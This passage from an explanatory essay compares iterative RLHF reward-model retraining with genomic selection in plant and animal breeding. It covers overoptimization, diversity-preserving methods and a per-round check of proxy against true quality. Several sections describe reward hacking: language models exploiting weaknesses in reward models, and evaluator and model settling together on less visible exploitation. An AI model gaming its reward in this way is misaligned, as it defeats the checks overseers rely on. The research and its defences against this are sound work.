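There were no more comparisons in the latest round than in round one, so the improvement must come from their being more recent. The further gain from using the comparisons from all rounds probably comes from having four times as much data, since Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce overoptimization.

In the barley simulation, by contrast, discarding old data eventually helped slightly. One likely reason is that Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original language model in each round of this comparison, so the model again produced answers like the earlier ones before reaching new ones, while the barley population never returned to its founders.

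The gap between the proxy score and the true score narrowed with each round. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth. The levelling is partly a good sign, because retraining has less to correct when the proxy already agrees with the target. Averaging the old and new reward models worked no better than using the latest one when the proxies had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, combining the models worked almost as well as pooling all the data.

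Retraining can also reinforce errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that the reward model's next training data depends on the language model's answers. If the language model exploits a weakness in the reward model, the new data consists largely of exploitative answers. In the paper's numerical experiments, the solution first approached the optimum and then drifted away, despite constant retraining. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often helped.

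Their remedy uses the change in scores from one retraining to the next. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model had overrated that answer and may still do so, so the method lowers the score further. They tested a version of this over 500 rounds of best-of-8 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On 817 questions, its answers won 242 times against those from ordinary retraining, lost 201 times and tied 374 times, which is weak evidence of a benefit. A version with access to the true preferences did much better, winning 440 to 256, but a developer would not have those preferences for every candidate.

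### Evaluators that change during training

Several methods update the evaluator without collecting new human judgements. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) adjusts the reward model at every step using groups of answers from the current language model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also adapts the reward model to the language model as training proceeds. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model looks for new ways the trained model is exploiting the reward and writes a penalty for each. These penalties apply from the next batch onward.

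These evaluators are updated, but they learn about the target only from their own judgements or those of other models. Any error those judgements share can therefore survive every update. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the evaluator and the language model may settle together on a new, less visible form of exploitation.

Results from updating the evaluator during training are promising so far. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trained an evaluator together with an 8-billion-parameter language model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the language model scored 3.4 to 13.0 points higher on four benchmarks than one trained with a fixed 235-billion-parameter evaluator. It also scored higher with another judge. *CoRe* (2026) found that a video generator learned to exploit a fixed reward model, so it continually refits the reward model on the generator's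 current videos.

An updated evaluator can be worse than a fixed one in some respects. In *JET* (2026), an evolving judge predicted the reward for partly completed tasks with about 24% less error than a judge with fixed criteria, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. Updating also requires more model calls. In the setup of *EvoRubrics* (2026), a batch of 32 answers needs 32 calls to an outside model when the criteria are fixed, and 40 when another model revises them at each step.

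### Variation lost despite updating

Wientjes and colleagues re-estimated breeding values in every one of their 50 simulated generations, using measurements from the previous three. Their populations still lost variation, and gained less and less per generation. These figures are for traits with purely additive genes:

| Basis of selection | Genetic variance left after 50 generations | Loss in the number of variable genes |
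|---|---|---|
| Updated marker scores | Less than 20% | About 40% |
| The measured trait itself | About 40% | About 20% |

Marker scores that included the candidates' own measurements had an accuracy of about 0.83 at the start, compared with about 0.62 for selection on the measured trait, and they produced faster gains at first. But after 50 generations, selection on the trait had produced more total gain than marker scores without those measurements. When genes interacted, it also produced more total gain than marker scores with the measurements.

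A better evaluator may therefore bring a population to its limit sooner. Part of the variation is lost because selection succeeds and useful variants become fixed. The rest is wasted, because marker models tend to underestimate the effects of rare variants and the breeder loses some that would have been useful later.

Interactions also made old data go out of date faster. Wientjes and colleagues calculated the true breeding values of generation-50 animals using the average gene effects from three generations earlier. These values had a correlation of about 0.87 with the current ones, compared with 1.00 for additive genes. Even an evaluator that had known every gene's effect perfectly would have become noticeably less accurate in three generations.

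Real herds seem to lose variation more slowly than these simulated ones. The comparison is also per generation, and breeders who select on DNA can often complete a generation much faster.

### Keeping rare variants and unrelated parents

Jannink found a simple way to save some of the rare variants. The method divides each marker's estimated effect by the square root of the favourable variant's current frequency. If two variants each have an estimated effect of +1, one at 4% frequency gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and one at 64% gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. The breeder recalculates the weights in each cycle, so a variant loses its extra weight as it spreads.

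The weighted score is less accurate at first because, by design, it misstates the candidates' current value. But making rare variants more common increases the genetic variance. A variant contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency, so raising p from 4% to 20% roughly quadruples its contribution. The added variance made up for most of the lost accuracy within a few cycles.

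After 20 seasons, the weighted score had produced 14 to 28% more total gain than the ordinary one, with little loss of gain in the early seasons. Rare variants had larger effects in this simulation, which favours the method. When Jannink removed that advantage, the extra gain was still 10 to 15%. Breeders could also sell the plants with the best ordinary scores and use those with the best weighted scores as parents.

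Another approach, *optimum contribution selection*, limits how much closely related parents contribute to the next generation. Pook and colleagues used a program that balances the parents' scores against their relatedness and allows each plant to be a parent only once. With updated marker effects and no outside plants, the best balance raised total gain after 30 cycles from 6.80 to 8.71 standard deviations. A light emphasis on diversity improved both gain and remaining variation, but the strongest emphasis had still not improved gain after 30 cycles.

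Milder selection slowed early gains more noticeably. Keeping 100 plants per cycle instead of 30 raised the final gain to 8.45, but took 10 to 15 cycles to move ahead. Bringing in outside plants took 15 to 20 cycles to catch up, because the newcomers were slightly worse than the breeder's own. Preserving variation helped little with the frozen score, because a breeder who can't tell which plants are better can't make much use of it. The best balance of relatedness raised the total only from 3.40 to 3.70, and milder selection only to 3.63.

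### Variation in language models

Developers can keep a model's answers varied by adding an *entropy bonus* to the reward, equal to a constant α times the entropy of the answers. The best strategy is then to give each answer with a probability proportional to e^(score/α). If α is 0.5 and the scores of two possible answers differ by 1, the model should give the better one 88% of the time, rather than every time as it would without the bonus. Unlike Jannink's weights, the bonus protects bad answers as well as promising ones, and a model can increase it just by varying its wording.

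Restarting from the original model restores all of its variety. A breeder could do the same by returning to stored seed from the founders with better marker effects. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting with two alternatives:

- Continuing from the latest model worked worst. Its entropy fell, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.
- Starting from a blend of earlier and later models brought steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover.
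- Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, despite the lost progress.

All three methods used a newly trained reward model in each round, so a new evaluator could not correct a model that had lost variety or learned undesirable behavior. Blending might overtake restarting in a longer experiment, since it improved considerably with larger reward models.

New prompts also add variation. For each version of its social chat model, Meta rebuilt the training set from recent conversations. According to Nie and colleagues, the team removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each chat character at 3% of the conversations, much as a breeder limits the descendants of one founder. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Meta changed the reward models, data and training methods between versions, so the contribution of the new prompts is unknown.

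| Method | Test over several rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on rare favourable variants | 20 simulated seasons (Jannink) | 10–28% more total gain |
| Limits on relatedness | 30 simulated cycles (Pook and colleagues) | 28% more total gain with updated marker effects |
| Outside plants | 30 simulated cycles (Pook and colleagues) | 37% more total gain with updated marker effects |
| Restart from the original model | Four rounds (Wolf and colleagues) | Best of three starting points |
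| New prompts | 15 versions (Nie and colleagues) | Mostly higher engagement, but no separate test of the prompts |
| Entropy bonus | Not included in the four-round experiment | Unknown for this setting |

### A check for each round

A breeder or developer can find out which remedy is needed by measuring the target in a small part of each round:

1. Draw a random sample of the current candidates before selecting any. The top scorers alone won't do, because their proxy scores are too similar to give a useful correlation.
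2. Measure the target in the sample. Its correlation with the proxy gives the accuracy, and its standard deviation shows how much variation is left.
3. Multiply selection intensity, accuracy and standard deviation to get the predicted gain.
4. After the next round, measure a random sample of the new candidates alongside some of the old ones. The difference between their averages is the realized gain.

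Measuring both groups together prevents a good summer or a more lenient group of judges from looking like progress. Random measurement error makes accuracy look too low and the standard deviation too high, but these two biases cancel in the predicted gain.

Suppose a developer keeps the best of every four answers and trains the model on the selected answers. Each round, the developer also has people rate 400 random answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The selection intensity is 1.03, and the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 6 in every round.

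| Round | Rise in proxy score | Accuracy | Standard deviation of target | Predicted gain | Realized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 0.40 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.9 | −1.5 |

The proxy score has risen by 18.6 points and its curve shows no sign of a problem, but true quality has risen by only 8.1 points and is now falling. The answers in round 3 still differ widely in quality, so the developer should retrain the evaluator. If accuracy had stayed at 0.60 while the standard deviation fell to 1.5, the predicted gain would also have been 0.9, but the right response would have been new prompts or a restart.

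The realized loss in round 3 is too far from the prediction for sampling error to explain. Either the highest-scoring answers were worse than the overall correlation suggested, or training failed to reproduce them. Rating some of the selected answers, as well as the random sample, would show which. If the selected answers are already worse than the random sample, the problem is in the evaluator.

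Small samples can miss a serious decline in accuracy. With 100 measured candidates per round, a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, compared with about three times with 400 candidates. The random sample can also serve as training data after the accuracy is calculated. In the barley simulation, random lines were almost as useful for training as the highest-scoring lines.

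Meta's figures show why predictions should be compared with outcomes. Before the public launch, its reward models scored each new version higher than the previous one in 53.6 to 57.6% of comparisons, but people preferred the new version in only 50.2 to 52.5%. Version 12, which failed, had a high predicted win rate on prompts from users but a rate of only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The team now treats such a difference as a warning and tries to keep the predicted win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%.

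The check can also show that retraining is unnecessary. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen evaluator as the reward and tested it on the language model's own answers throughout training. The evaluator's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps in any of the stable runs.
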